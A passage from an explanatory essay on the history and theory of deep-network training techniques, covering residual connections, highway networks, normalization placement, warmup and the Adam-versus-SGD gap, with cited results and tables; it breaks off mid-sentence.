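Kaiming He and colleagues begin their 2015 paper with another case of degradation, this time on CIFAR-10. A plain network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, on the training images as well as on new ones. Overfitting cannot explain this, because an overfitted network does well on its training images. A plain network with 110 layers got more than 60 per cent of the images wrong. With residual connections, the test error instead fell as layers were added, from 8.75 per cent at 20 layers to 6.97 per cent at 56 and 6.43 per cent at 110.

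The formula for a residual block is:

y = F(x) + x

A residual block computes y = F(x) + x, where x is the input, y is the output and F is a group of two or three layers. Suppose the best output for an input of 5 is 5.1. Plain layers have to produce 5.1, while F only has to produce 0.1. He and colleagues guessed that most layers in a deep network should make small changes like this. In support, they found that the layers of residual networks generally produced smaller outputs than those of plain networks, and that the outputs shrank further as networks got deeper. They saw no advantage when F contained just one layer. The addition needs no extra parameters and almost no computation, so they could compare plain and residual networks that were the same size and used about the same amount of computation.

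They then built deeper networks for ImageNet. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the right category is not among the network's five best guesses:

| Network | Billion multiply-adds per image | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a leading plain network from 2014 | 15.3 | 9.33% |
| Plain, 34 layers | 3.6 | 10.02% |
| Residual, 34 layers | 3.6 | 7.76% |
| Residual, 50 layers | 3.8 | 6.71% |
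| Residual, 101 layers | 7.6 | 6.05% |
| Residual, 152 layers | 11.3 | 5.71% |

The 34-layer residual network beat VGG-16 with less than a quarter of the computation per image. Residual connections explain only part of this result, because the plain 34-layer network came fairly close to VGG-16 without them, using the same amount of computation as the residual version. Adding them lowered the error by 2.3 percentage points. They also let He and colleagues keep improving the network by adding layers, which matters more for a laboratory with spare computing power. Combining six residual networks reduced the error to 3.57 per cent and won the 2015 ImageNet classification competition.

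More depth did not always reduce test error. A 1,202-layer network reached a training error below 0.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, but its test error was 7.93 per cent, worse than that of a 110-layer network. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the larger network had 19.4 million parameters and the dataset had only 50,000 training images.

### Forerunners with gates

He and colleagues did not claim to have invented shortcuts past layers, and they cite textbooks from the 1990s that describe a direct connection from a network's input to its output. A more influential forerunner was long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. In the form that later became standard, an LSTM updates its memory at every word like this:

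new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its input. When the forget gate is close to 1 and the input gate is close to 0, the memory stays almost unchanged, so the network can retain information over many words.

In May 2015, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, applied the same idea to the layers of a feedforward network. With H(x) for what a plain layer would produce and T for a gate that the network computes from x, each layer gives:

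y = T × H(x) + (1 − T) × x

If a highway layer's input x is 5, its transformed value H(x) is 9 and its gate T is 0.1, the output is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4. The gates start nearly closed, so each layer at first mostly copies its input. On handwritten digits, plain networks did worse as they grew from 10 layers to 100, while highway networks did not. A 900-layer highway network was still training when the paper was written and had shown no sign of difficulty. The longer version, *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), followed in July and mentions pilot runs with more than 1,000 layers.

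A residual block is simpler because it has no gates and adds the whole input to the whole of F. He and colleagues call highway networks concurrent work and stress that a gate can close a highway network's shortcut, whereas theirs is always open. They also note that highway networks had not become more accurate at depths beyond 100 layers. On CIFAR-10, the best highway network had 19 layers and an error of 7.54 per cent, about one percentage point higher than that of the 110-layer residual network.

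If a reviewer had blocked the residual paper in December 2015, researchers would still have had a published way to train very deep networks. They would have lost some accuracy, at least until someone tried leaving out the gates.

### A thousand layers

A few months later the same team measured how much the gates increased the error. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) replaced the plain shortcut in their 110-layer network with several alternatives. The original network had a test error of 6.61 per cent on CIFAR-10. With highway-style gates, the error was 8.70 per cent at best, even after a search for good starting values. With a gate on the shortcut alone, the error was 6.91 per cent, but only when the gate started almost fully open.

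Halving the signal on each shortcut made training fail. The network has 54 residual blocks, so a signal that travels only along the shortcuts shrinks by a factor of 2⁵⁴, or about 18 million billion. With clean shortcuts, the value that reaches block L is the value from any earlier block l plus everything added in between:

x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + … + F(x_{L−1})

The original residual networks did not quite satisfy this equation, because they set negative values to zero after each addition. In 2016 He and colleagues moved that operation and batch normalization to the start of F, which leaves only additions on the main path, as in the pre-norm transformer. The change helped most in the deepest network:

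| Layers | Error with the original block | Error with the new block |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 6.61% | 6.37% |
| 164 | 5.93% | 5.46% |
| 1,001 | 7.61% | 4.92% |

The new block produced an improvement of 0.24 percentage points at 110 layers, one-eleventh of the improvement at 1,001 layers. A reviewer could have learned from these results in March 2016 that small experiments can understate how much a technique helps at larger scale.

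In the appendix, the team also noted that they still used 400 steps of warmup on CIFAR-10 but that the new block did not need it. Xiong and colleagues reported much the same about pre-norm transformers four years later.

### What people noticed at the time

Residual connections won recognition quickly. In 2015, He and colleagues won the ImageNet classification competition and took first place in four others, which involved finding and outlining objects in images. Their paper received the best-paper award at the 2016 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, and Hardt and Ma (2016), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, wrote of the "immense success" of residual networks. Batch normalization was also prominent, since Ioffe and Szegedy reported a lower error on ImageNet than the estimate for human raters. Of the three techniques, layer normalization best fits the label "unglamorous".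 Its gains were moderate, and it did poorly on image tasks, which then attracted the most attention. It was apparently never formally published.

Few people could have foreseen what residual connections would do for language models. He and colleagues came closest with one sentence saying they expect their principle to apply to "other vision and non-vision problems", but they name no example outside vision. The evidence on depth in language was also discouraging. *Learning Over Long Time Lags* (2016) reports that neural language models gained nothing from more than two highway layers. Ba and colleagues did work with language, but they used recurrent networks, and the transformer did not yet exist.

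The papers also differ in how openly they discuss size:

| Paper | What it claims about depth or size | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Ioffe and Szegedy, February 2015 | Faster training, with no claim about larger models | 13.6 million parameters |
| Srivastava and colleagues, May 2015 | Training at "virtually arbitrary depth" | 100 layers, with 900 in progress |
| He and colleagues, December 2015 | Better accuracy from "considerably increased depth" | 152 layers on ImageNet, 1,202 on CIFAR-10 |
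| He and colleagues, March 2016 | "Much room to exploit" in depth | 200 layers on ImageNet, 1,001 on CIFAR-10 |
| Ba and colleagues, July 2016 | One remark about very large distributed models | A sentence encoder trained for a month |
| Zhang and Sennrich, October 2019 | The cost of layer normalization becomes severe in larger, deeper networks | The base transformer of 2017 |

When these researchers wrote about size, they mostly meant the number of layers, but language models also grew by having far more parameters in each layer. The 1,001-layer network had 10.2 million parameters, or about 10,000 per layer. Gopher has less than a tenth as many layers, with about 3.5 billion parameters in each. A reviewer looking for ambitious claims about depth would have flagged highway networks first and might have passed over layer normalization. Yet the 2017 transformer used layer normalization in every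 block and had no highway gates.

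## What theory says the four techniques do

Researchers used all four techniques for years before they had good explanations of why they worked. Most of the main theoretical results date from 2019 to 2024, when the techniques were already standard. A mathematical reason why models fail without a technique would be better evidence that the technique is needed than the fact that people habitually use it. Some of the arguments are also short enough that a reviewer could have worked them out when the papers introducing the techniques appeared.

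### The direct path for gradients

He and colleagues published their argument for residual connections in March 2016, three months after the original paper. It needs only the chain rule. Take a network in which each layer passes on a single number. A plain layer computes F(x), so a small nudge to x changes the output by F′ times the nudge, where F′ is the slope of F. A residual block computes x + F(x), so the same nudge changes the output by 1 + F′ times. Backpropagation multiplies these factors:

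- Plain layers: F′ × F′ × F′ × …
- Residual blocks: (1 + F′) × (1 + F′) × (1 + F′) × …

If every slope is 0.1, ten plain layers pass back one ten-billionth of the gradient, while ten residual blocks pass back 2.6 times the gradient. If every slope is zero, the plain layers pass back nothing and the residual blocks pass back the whole gradient. For a full network, the result is:

gradient at block l = gradient at block L × (1 + S)

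Here S is the rate at which the total added between the two blocks changes with the input to block l. The 1 comes from the direct path, which bypasses all the weights in between. The gradient could vanish only if S were −1, and He and colleagues think S is unlikely to be −1 for all the examples in a batch.

Multiplying the shortcut by anything replaces the 1 in the gradient with a product of those factors, which shrinks or grows with depth. Kaiming He and colleagues tried putting a small learned layer on each shortcut. This had worked well in a 34-layer network with 16 blocks, but in a 110-layer network with 54 blocks it raised the test error from 6.61 to 12.22 per cent. The training error rose too, even though the learned layers could have copied their inputs exactly, so they attributed the problem to optimization rather than to a limit on what the network could represent.

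The argument has two gaps. A direct path stops gradients from vanishing but not from growing. The argument also doesn't explain the degradation that led to residual networks, because He and colleagues had found healthy gradients in their plain 34-layer network. *Learning Identity Mappings with Residual Gates* (2016) points instead to how easily a residual layer can copy its input. It can do so with weights of zero, whereas a plain layer has to learn the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), which is presumably harder. The paper adds that a residual layer's random starting weights are still some distance from zero.

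### Attention without skip paths

A second reason for residual connections, which appeared in March 2021, applies only to attention. In an attention sub-layer, each position computes a weighted average of information from all positions. Averaging makes things more alike, so a stack of these layers tends to give every token the same list of numbers. Researchers call this rank collapse, because a table whose rows are all identical has a rank of one. Once the lists are identical, they no longer distinguish one word of the input from another.

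Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, proved that the collapse is extremely fast in a network with only attention layers. Write r for the size of the differences between tokens. The proof then goes roughly like this:

1. Attention scores come from multiplying pairs of token lists. The part of the scores that can make two positions weight the text differently involves two differences multiplied together, so its size is about r².
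2. When r is small, r² is tiny, so every position uses nearly the same weights and computes nearly the same average.
3. The differences that survive come from the small variation in the weights (r²) multiplied by the differences between the tokens (r). Their size is about r³.

More exactly, the new r is at most c × r³, where c is larger when the layer's weights are larger. Suppose that c = 1, that r starts at 0.5, and that the layers are as bad as the bound allows:

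| Attention layers | r when each layer cubes it | r if each layer only halved it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.000000007 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.031 |

Halving at each layer is exponential decay, while cubing is doubly exponential, because L layers raise the starting value to the power 3^L, which itself grows exponentially with L.

The guarantee holds only when the weights and the initial differences are small. With c = 1 and r = 2, the bound after one layer is 8, which does not guarantee collapse. Dong and colleagues consider the condition pessimistic because they saw collapse in many networks that did not meet it.

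Skip paths can prevent the collapse by letting information bypass some of the layers. With three layers and one attention head in each, information can take eight routes, including one that avoids all three layers and delivers the input unchanged. Dong and colleagues proved that, because of this route, some choices of weights preserve the differences between tokens at any depth. They did not prove that every network with skip paths avoids collapse, and they left a tighter result as an open problem. The feed-forward sub-layers can also slow the collapse, but layer normalization can't, because shifting and rescaling each token's list does not raise the rank of the table.

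They also removed the skip paths from three trained transformers (BERT, ALBERT and XLNet), and the tokens quickly became alike in all three. But they did not retrain the models, so the feed-forward sub-layers received unfamiliar inputs, and they expect the collapse to be slower after retraining. In a toy task with a one-layer transformer applied repeatedly, collapse without skip paths was hardly visible once they widened the model from 32 to 128 numbers per token. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against stacking only attention layers, but weaker evidence that a full transformer needs skip paths, because someone might find weights that keep c large enough.

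### Where the normalization sits

Xiong and colleagues worked out in February 2020 why moving the normalization changes how a transformer trains. In three steps, they compared the gradients of the two layouts at the start of training.

The argument starts with the size of the values on the main path. In a post-norm transformer, the sum entering each normalization step has an expected squared length of 1.5d at every depth, where d is the number of values per token. In a pre-norm transformer, the squared length of the main path grows with depth and is between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d after l layers.

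Second, normalization divides its input by the input's size, so during the backward pass it divides the gradient by that size too.

The last normalization step in a pre-norm transformer shrinks the gradient because its input is large. By these formulas, it shrinks the gradient about three to five times as much as its post-norm counterpart in a 24-layer model, and about six to ten times as much in a 96-layer model. The upper bound on the gradient of the last feed-forward layer is proportional to d√(ln d) for post-norm at any depth, and is smaller by a factor of √L for pre-norm, where L is the number of layers.

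Xiong and colleagues derived these results by assuming a single attention head that starts by weighting all positions equally. Because an upper bound doesn't show that a gradient is actually large, they also measured gradients in real models with 6 to 14 layers in each half. The gradient of the last feed-forward layer stayed at about 1.6 in post-norm models at every depth tested, but shrank with depth in pre-norm models. Within a post-norm model, the gradients were largest near the output, so a learning rate that suited the lower layers was too high for the upper ones.

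This fits their training experiments. The post-norm translation model scored about 34 BLEU with 4,000 steps of warmup and 31.16 with 500. With 500 steps and the peak learning rate doubled to 0.001, it scored only 2.77. A very low fixed learning rate worked to some extent without warmup, but training was much slower. The pre-norm model learned faster even without warmup, doing about as well after 9 passes through the data as the post-norm model did after 15.

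They found a similar saving on BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in hidden words. The pre-norm version took about 500,000 updates to reach the same validation loss as the post-norm version did in about 700,000. (One sentence in the paper reverses these figures, but its claim of a 40 per cent speed-up only makes sense in this order.) Part of the gain came from tripling the pre-norm version's learning rate, to a level at which the post-norm version diverged.

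The link between normalization placement and warmup has held up better than the explanation for it, because large gradients may not be the direct cause of the instability. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes later work that found no such imbalance in the post-norm encoder, the half of a translation model that reads the source text, and attributed the instability to an amplification effect. A post-norm block relies more on its sub-layer than on its shortcut, so a small change in the weights shifts the model's output more. Correcting for this made post-norm models train reliably and outperform pre-norm ones.

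### Two accounts of warmup

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond* that Adam needs warmup because its first estimate of a parameter's typical gradient size comes from a single batch. On step one, Adam multiplies the gradient g by 1/|g|, which is 1 when g is 1 and 10,000 when g is 0.0001. If gradients follow a bell curve around zero, values very close to zero are common enough to make the variance of this multiplier infinite. The step can't exceed its usual limit, but a parameter whose gradient is almost pure noise moves as far as any other. More gradients steady the estimate, but with 5 of them the variance is still over 100 times what it is with 500.

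Liu and colleagues tested this on a German-English transformer, whose training loss ended near 10 without warmup and below 3 with it. When they let Adam collect squared gradients for 2,000 steps before changing any weights, the model trained properly without warmup. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, which limits the multiplier, avoided the worst failure but gave a much poorer model. Their optimizer, RAdam, leaves out the division for the first few steps and then scales the learning rate according to how reliable the estimate has become.

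Unreliable estimates do not fully explain the need for warmup, because plain SGD makes no such estimates and also needed it. When Xiong and colleagues trained their post-norm model with SGD and no warmup, its BLEU score was barely above zero after 15 passes through the data.

The other account concerns the shape of the loss. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. Suppose the loss is 5x², which has a curvature of 10. Each SGD step multiplies x by 1 − 10 × learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, x reaches the minimum in one step. A rate of 0.25 multiplies x by −1.5, so x goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25 and keeps growing in magnitude. For any such curve, x diverges when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, which is 0.2 here.

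Training can recover if the learning rate goes slightly over the limit. The loss jumps, but the weights usually move to a flatter region, where the same rate is safe. If the rate is far too high, training never recovers. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024) found that warmup helps mainly by letting the sharpness fall gradually, so that the network can tolerate a higher learning rate later. In its experiments with image networks and small transformers, the final result depended mostly on the peak learning rate, and a longer warmup to the same peak added little.

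For Adam, the curvature that matters is what remains after Adam rescales each parameter. In one small network that Kalra and Barkeshli trained, this curvature started at around a million, while the limit for stable training at a learning rate of 0.001 was 38,000. They used the whole dataset in every batch, so a shortage of data could not explain the high curvature. The cause was again parameters whose first gradients were close to zero. In both accounts, then, the same parameters cause the problem, but for different reasons.

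One of their tests favours the sharpness account. They started Adam's average of squared gradients at random values of the right overall size instead of at zero, and training improved. Random values contain no information about individual parameters, so they can't have made the estimates more accurate. Collecting squared gradients for 2,000 steps, as Liu and colleagues did, would help under either account.

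Kalra and Barkeshli recommend starting the average at the first squared gradient, in a version they call GI-Adam. Both this and RAdam amount to an automatic warmup. With β₂ at 0.999, their formulas scale the learning rate by these factors:

| Step | RAdam | GI-Adam | Linear warmup over 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
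| 4,000 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1 |

Their experiments were small, as they acknowledge, and they did not vary β₁, β₂ or ε.

Newer work mostly builds on the curvature idea. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, assume the curvature is at most a constant plus a multiple of the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. For example, if the limit is 1 + 2 × gap, the curvature can be as high as 21 when the gap is 10 but only 5 when the gap is 2, so the safe learning rate rises about fourfold as the loss falls. They prove that training converges faster with a learning rate that follows this rule than with a fixed one, and in their tests the rule matched a tuned linear warmup. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025) also studies a learning rate that rises as the gap closes.

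*Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (2026) tested an adaptive schedule on a language model with 210 million parameters and found that it did at least as well as the best warmup length chosen by hand. Training with Lion, an optimizer that uses only the signs of averaged gradients, diverged when the hand-picked warmup was too short. These results suggest that adaptive schedules can replace a hand-set warmup, though they still keep the early steps small.

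### Three accounts of Adam's advantage

SGD trains convolutional image networks about as well as Adam does, but it usually does much worse on transformers. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, each of which implies a different way to close the gap:

| Proposed cause | SGD should catch up if |
|---|---|
| Occasional huge gradients | Batches are large enough to average out the noise |
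| Rare words | All classes are about equally common |
| Different curvature in different parts of the network | The parts have similar curvature |

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, proposed the first. They measured how far the gradient of each batch was from the average gradient. For an image network the distances clustered around a typical value, but for BERT a few were enormous, which made the distribution heavy-tailed. If most gradients are about 1 and one is 1,000, SGD takes a single step a thousand times too long. They proved that SGD can fail to converge when the noise has infinite variance, and that clipping (capping the size of each gradient) fixes this. In practice, clipping the whole gradient sped SGD up but still left it behind Adam. To beat Adam on BERT, they had to cap each parameter's gradient separately, with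 a cap that adapted during training.

Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested whether heavy-tailed noise explains Adam's advantage by increasing the batch until it contained the whole dataset, which removes sampling noise. On three language tasks, Adam's advantage did not shrink, and on some it grew. Sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction, did badly with small batches but closed most of the gap with Adam when using the full dataset. Heavy-tailed noise may still affect training with small batches, but it can't be the main reason for Adam's advantage.

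Some of the same researchers then proposed rare words as the cause. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. Each rare word contributes little to the loss, but together they make up much of the text. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a simple model in which each class has one weight w and contributes (class frequency) × w²/2 to the loss. Each step of gradient descent then gives:

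new w = (1 − learning rate × class frequency) × old w

Suppose one class makes up half the data and another makes up 0.05 per cent. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 2 solves the common class in one step, but it diverges on that class if the rate is above 4. At a rate of 2, the rare class's weight shrinks by 0.1 per cent per step, so it takes about 700 steps to halve. Sign descent moves both weights equally fast regardless of class frequency, and Adam behaves similarly.

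Kunstner and colleagues recreated the same problem outside language by adding about 10,000 new classes, with five images each, to a dataset of handwritten digits, so that half the images belonged to rare classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both. A residual network gave a similar result on photographs when the classes followed Zipf's law, but the two optimizers did about equally well when the classes were the same size. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD. The researchers do not claim that imbalance is the only cause of Adam's advantage, and they note that gradient descent can learn rare classes quickly if the examples have almost nothing in common.

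Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) published the third explanation, in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, in the same month. They found that curvature differed greatly between a transformer's blocks of parameters (the embeddings, each attention table, the feed-forward weights) but was similar across the blocks of a convolutional network. The overall distribution of curvature showed no important difference between the two kinds of network. The paper's score for the average difference between blocks was about 0.1 for two convolutional networks, 53 for BERT, 83 for GPT-2 and 286 for a transformer that classifies images.

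Differences in curvature between blocks of a network are a problem for SGD because it has only one learning rate. Suppose one block has curvatures between 1 and 2 and another has curvatures between 1,000 and 2,000. The second block limits the learning rate to 0.001, which is far too low for the first. With a separate rate for each block, both would train quickly. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) states that, for bowl-shaped losses, the time gradient descent needs depends on the ratio of the highest to the lowest curvature in the whole network, here 2,000, while Adam's depends on the largest such ratio within a single block, here 2. The paper acknowledges that it did not check whether image networks satisfy one of the assumptions behind this comparison.

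This explanation passed a test outside transformers. Zhang and colleagues found large differences between blocks in an image classifier that uses no attention, and SGD did worse than Adam on it. They found smaller differences in a pretrained GPT-2 model. When they trained that model further on new data, SGD was slower than Adam but reached a similar loss.

The two 2024 papers disagree about whether SGD trains transformers to classify photographs as well as Adam does. The ImageNet categories are about equally common, so rare classes can't put SGD at a disadvantage. Consistent with this, Kunstner and colleagues found that SGD and Adam reduced the training loss about equally well. Zhang and colleagues found that SGD did significantly worse, on the model with the highest block score. Differences in the models or training settings could explain the conflict, but it is unclear which cause matters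 more. The two causes can overlap, since Kunstner and colleagues showed that unequal word frequencies produce unequal curvature in a model's output layer.

### How the techniques depend on one another

Residual connections and normalization each correct a weakness in the other. Without normalization, residual connections allow the signal to grow from block to block. In the pre-norm layout, normalization divides each sub-layer's input by the size of the signal on the main path, so later blocks have less and less influence and the growth slows. Normalization alone can't stop attention from making the tokens' representations alike, so residual connections are needed to prevent this.

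Other changes besides moving the normalization can also make warmup unnecessary. Xiong and colleagues found that RAdam trained a post-norm model well without warmup but made little difference to a pre-norm model, where moving the normalization had already removed the problem. *GradInit* (2021) removed warmup from post-norm training by choosing better starting weights. Kalra and Barkeshli found that standard transformers start in a fairly flat region of the loss because normalization keeps their initial outputs small. Without the last normalization step, they start in a sharper region, where warmup should help more.

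A reviewer who blocked warmup in 2017 would therefore have removed one of at least four ways to get a transformer through its first few thousand training steps. The alternatives were not equally good, because post-norm models that train successfully tend to perform better than pre-norm ones. Without warmup, researchers might have ended up with a somewhat worse model or needed some months to find a substitute.

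### What a theorist could have worked out by 2017

Many of these arguments use only simple mathematics, and most of what they needed existed long before anyone published them:

| Result | Published | What it needed, and when that existed |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks keep a direct gradient path | March 2016 | The residual block, December 2015 |
| Adam's first estimates are unreliable | August 2019 | Adam's formula, December 2014 |
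| Gradient descent is slow on rare classes | February 2024 | Word frequencies and basic calculus, before 2014 |
| Attention alone makes tokens alike | March 2021 | The transformer, June 2017 |
| The position of normalization affects gradient size | February 2020 | The transformer, June 2017 |
| Transformer blocks differ in curvature | February 2024 | The transformer and a way to measure curvature, June 2017 at the earliest |

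The clearest missed opportunity concerns where to put normalization. In March 2016, Kaiming He and colleagues tried putting batch normalization after the addition in their 110-layer network, and the test error rose from 6.61 to 8.17 per cent. They attributed the rise to normalization altering the signal on the shortcut. Fifteen months later, Vaswani and colleagues put layer normalization in the same place in the original transformer. A reviewer who knew the earlier result could have predicted that the transformer would be hard to train and could have suggested the pre-norm layout.

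Rank collapse would have been harder to foresee. Mathematicians had proved by 1977 that repeated averaging of this kind converges exponentially to identical rows, and Dong and colleagues say the collapse of attention is perhaps unsurprising. But the much faster cubic rate depends on how attention computes its weights. A reviewer in December 2015 would have seen residual connections in an image network and had no reason to ask what they would do for attention. Even in 2017, a reviewer could easily have missed the differences between blocks, because the overall distribution of curvature looked normal.

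A reviewer could not have used these results to estimate how much computing power a technique would save in a large language model. They describe networks at the start of training, bowl-shaped losses or models far smaller than today's. Theory does suggest that skip paths and the position of normalization matter more as networks get deeper, but it doesn't quantify what would be lost without them. The explanations of Adam's advantage apply to any optimizer that adjusts its steps separately for each parameter, as AdaGrad and RMSProp already did.

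## Experiments that remove the techniques

The most direct test of whether large models need a technique is to train one without it. The answer depends on what the experimenters put in its place and how carefully they tune the replacement. Researchers have run this test most thoroughly for Adam, on language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. When SGD replaces Adam in these experiments, the final loss ranges from over 60 per cent higher to slightly lower.

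### Adam and its close relatives

Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models*, compared five optimizers on language models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, each trained on web text with about 20 tokens per parameter. The optimizers were SGD, Adam, Lion, Adafactor (which saves memory by storing only row and column averages of the squared gradients) and Signum (which averages the gradients and then uses only their signs). They tried learning rates spaced by a factor of about three, then varied the other settings one at a time. Adam, Lion, Adafactor and Signum reached about the same loss and tolerated a badly chosen learning rate about equally well. SGD reached a higher loss and was more sensitive to the learning rate.

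*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) breaks the tie with a closer look at one model size. Orvieto and Gower trained 160-million-parameter models on 3.2 billion tokens and used 582 full runs to find good settings for the following comparison. The results are in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

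| Optimizer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Adam | 21.86 |
| Signum | 23.23 |
| RMSProp without momentum | 27.04 |
| SGD, capping each parameter's averaged gradient | 33.40 |
| Signs of single gradients, without averaging | 36.78 |
| SGD, capping the length of the whole gradient | 37.76 |
| SGD without capping | 53.62 |

Signum closes 96 per cent of the perplexity gap between uncapped SGD and Adam, but capping the whole gradient is standard practice, and measured from capped SGD the share is 91 per cent. The remaining gap is 1.37 points. Adam reached Signum's final perplexity with three-quarters of the training budget, so a laboratory restricted to Signum would need about a third more compute to reach the same perplexity. The difference in loss is only 0.06, which is easy to miss on a chart that also includes SGD. The gap also depends on the length of the training texts. It was about 0.7 points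 with 512 tokens, the length Zhao and colleagues used, and 1.37 with 2,048.

Orvieto and Gower also turned off Adam's bias correction and found no effect at the best settings. This strengthens the case that researchers could have used RMSProp with momentum instead of Adam, although the runs used warmup, which may have made the correction redundant.

### Which parameters need Adam

Most parameters do not need the separate step size that Adam gives them. Zhao and colleagues first gave each layer a single shared scale. This worked badly until they gave each row of the last layer, which holds the weights for one token in the vocabulary, its own scale. The simplified optimizer then performed nearly as well as Adam. They next trained most of the network with SGD and kept adaptive steps only for the last layer and the gains in the normalization layers. This nearly matched the simplified optimizer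 and sometimes beat it, but the reverse arrangement, with SGD in the last layer and the normalization layers, performed worse.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, repeated the test part by part on a 50-million-parameter model, tuning the learning rate and momentum each time:

| Parts trained with Adam, the rest with SGD | Final training loss | Share of the gap closed |
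|---|---|---|
| None | 3.995 | 0% |
| Normalization layers | 3.962 | 11% |
| Embeddings (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers) | 3.891 | 33% |
| Output layer | 3.780 | 69% |
| Output and normalization layers | 3.737 | 83% |
| Output and normalization layers, and embeddings | 3.719 | 88% |
| Everything | 3.683 | 100% |

The output layer matters most, as expected if rare words are SGD's main problem. But rare words can't be the whole explanation. The same team trained a model on the human genome, written in five symbols, four of them about equally common, and SGD's loss still ended about 11 per cent higher than Adam's. The gap doesn't depend on attention either. When the team replaced attention with a type of convolution in a text model, SGD's disadvantage grew from 8 to 10 per cent.

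They also changed a residual image network one step at a time to see when Adam would begin to outperform SGD. In the original network, SGD's loss was 13 per cent lower than Adam's. Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization cut SGD's lead to 7 per cent. A smoother non-linear function then eliminated the lead, and a kind of convolution that needs less computation put Adam 12 per cent ahead. Part of the need for Adam therefore comes from other design choices, including layer normalization.

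### Small batches and large clusters

SGD's disadvantage shrinks when the batch is small. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens at three batch sizes:

| Tokens per batch | Adam's perplexity | SGD's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 28.77 | 30.76 |
| 131,072 | 28.20 | 33.08 |
| 524,288 | 29.36 | 65.94 |

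With batches of 16,384 tokens and longer training, SGD beat Adam on models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger run took five days on a single processor.

The comparison may be unfair to Adam, because Srećković and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.95 throughout. At that setting, Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last 20 batches, which contain very little text when batches are tiny. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping the number of tokens in the average fixed, so β₂ should rise from 0.95 to 0.9999 when the batch shrinks from 512 text sequences to one. In their experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, SGD without momentum, updating after every sequence, matched Adam with a batch of 512. But they had not tuned that Adam baseline, and Adam with a batch of one did better than either. On a 124-million-parameter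 model, where they did tune Adam's learning rate, SGD was slightly worse.

In 2026, Chenxiang Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern across text, photographs, genomes and molecules. In most cases, SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones. The two exceptions were the genome model, which did better with Adam even at a batch size of one, and a 50-layer image network, which still did better with SGD at a batch size of 65,536.

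Developers of very large models can't simply switch to small batches. They spread each batch over thousands of chips, and Marek and colleagues estimate that a chip needs at least several hundred tokens per step to stay busy. With 10,000 chips and 500 tokens each, the batch is 5 million tokens. With 16,384-token batches, each chip would get fewer than two tokens and would sit idle nearly all the time. Using fewer chips doesn't help, because the steps have to run one after another. Training on 10 trillion tokens would take about 610 million small steps, or nearly two years at a tenth of a second each. With the larger batch it would take 2 million steps, or under seven weeks even at two seconds each.

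Adam's advantage at scale is therefore partly that it shortens training time. If the small-batch results held for large models, a developer without Adam could train the same model with about the same number of operations, but far too slowly to be practical. A cap on total compute would not reflect this difference in time, just as it would not for the large-batch methods of Goyal and colleagues.

Srećković and colleagues compare SGD with sign descent, which behaves much like Adam, to explain why Adam gains more from a large batch. Suppose a parameter's true gradient is one-tenth as large as the noise in a single example. The sign of one example's gradient is right 54 per cent of the time, so in 100 steps the parameter moves the right way 54 times and the wrong way 46 times, a net gain of 8 steps. With 100 examples per batch, the sign is right 84 per cent of the time and the net gain is 68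 steps. SGD's average step equals the learning rate times the true gradient, whatever the batch size, so SGD can benefit from a larger batch only through a higher learning rate.

In language models, raising SGD's learning rate soon makes training fail. Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, found that SGD diverged at rates above 0.5, while Adam's division gave it the equivalent of rates between 100 and 10,000. They traced the failures to two things. The gradients of individual layers sometimes jumped, and in the output layer the rows for common words had much larger gradients than the rest. They capped the size of each layer's step and, in the output layer, each word's averaged gradient. SGD could then use learning rates of 100 to 300, with batches of 0.5 to 1 million tokens:

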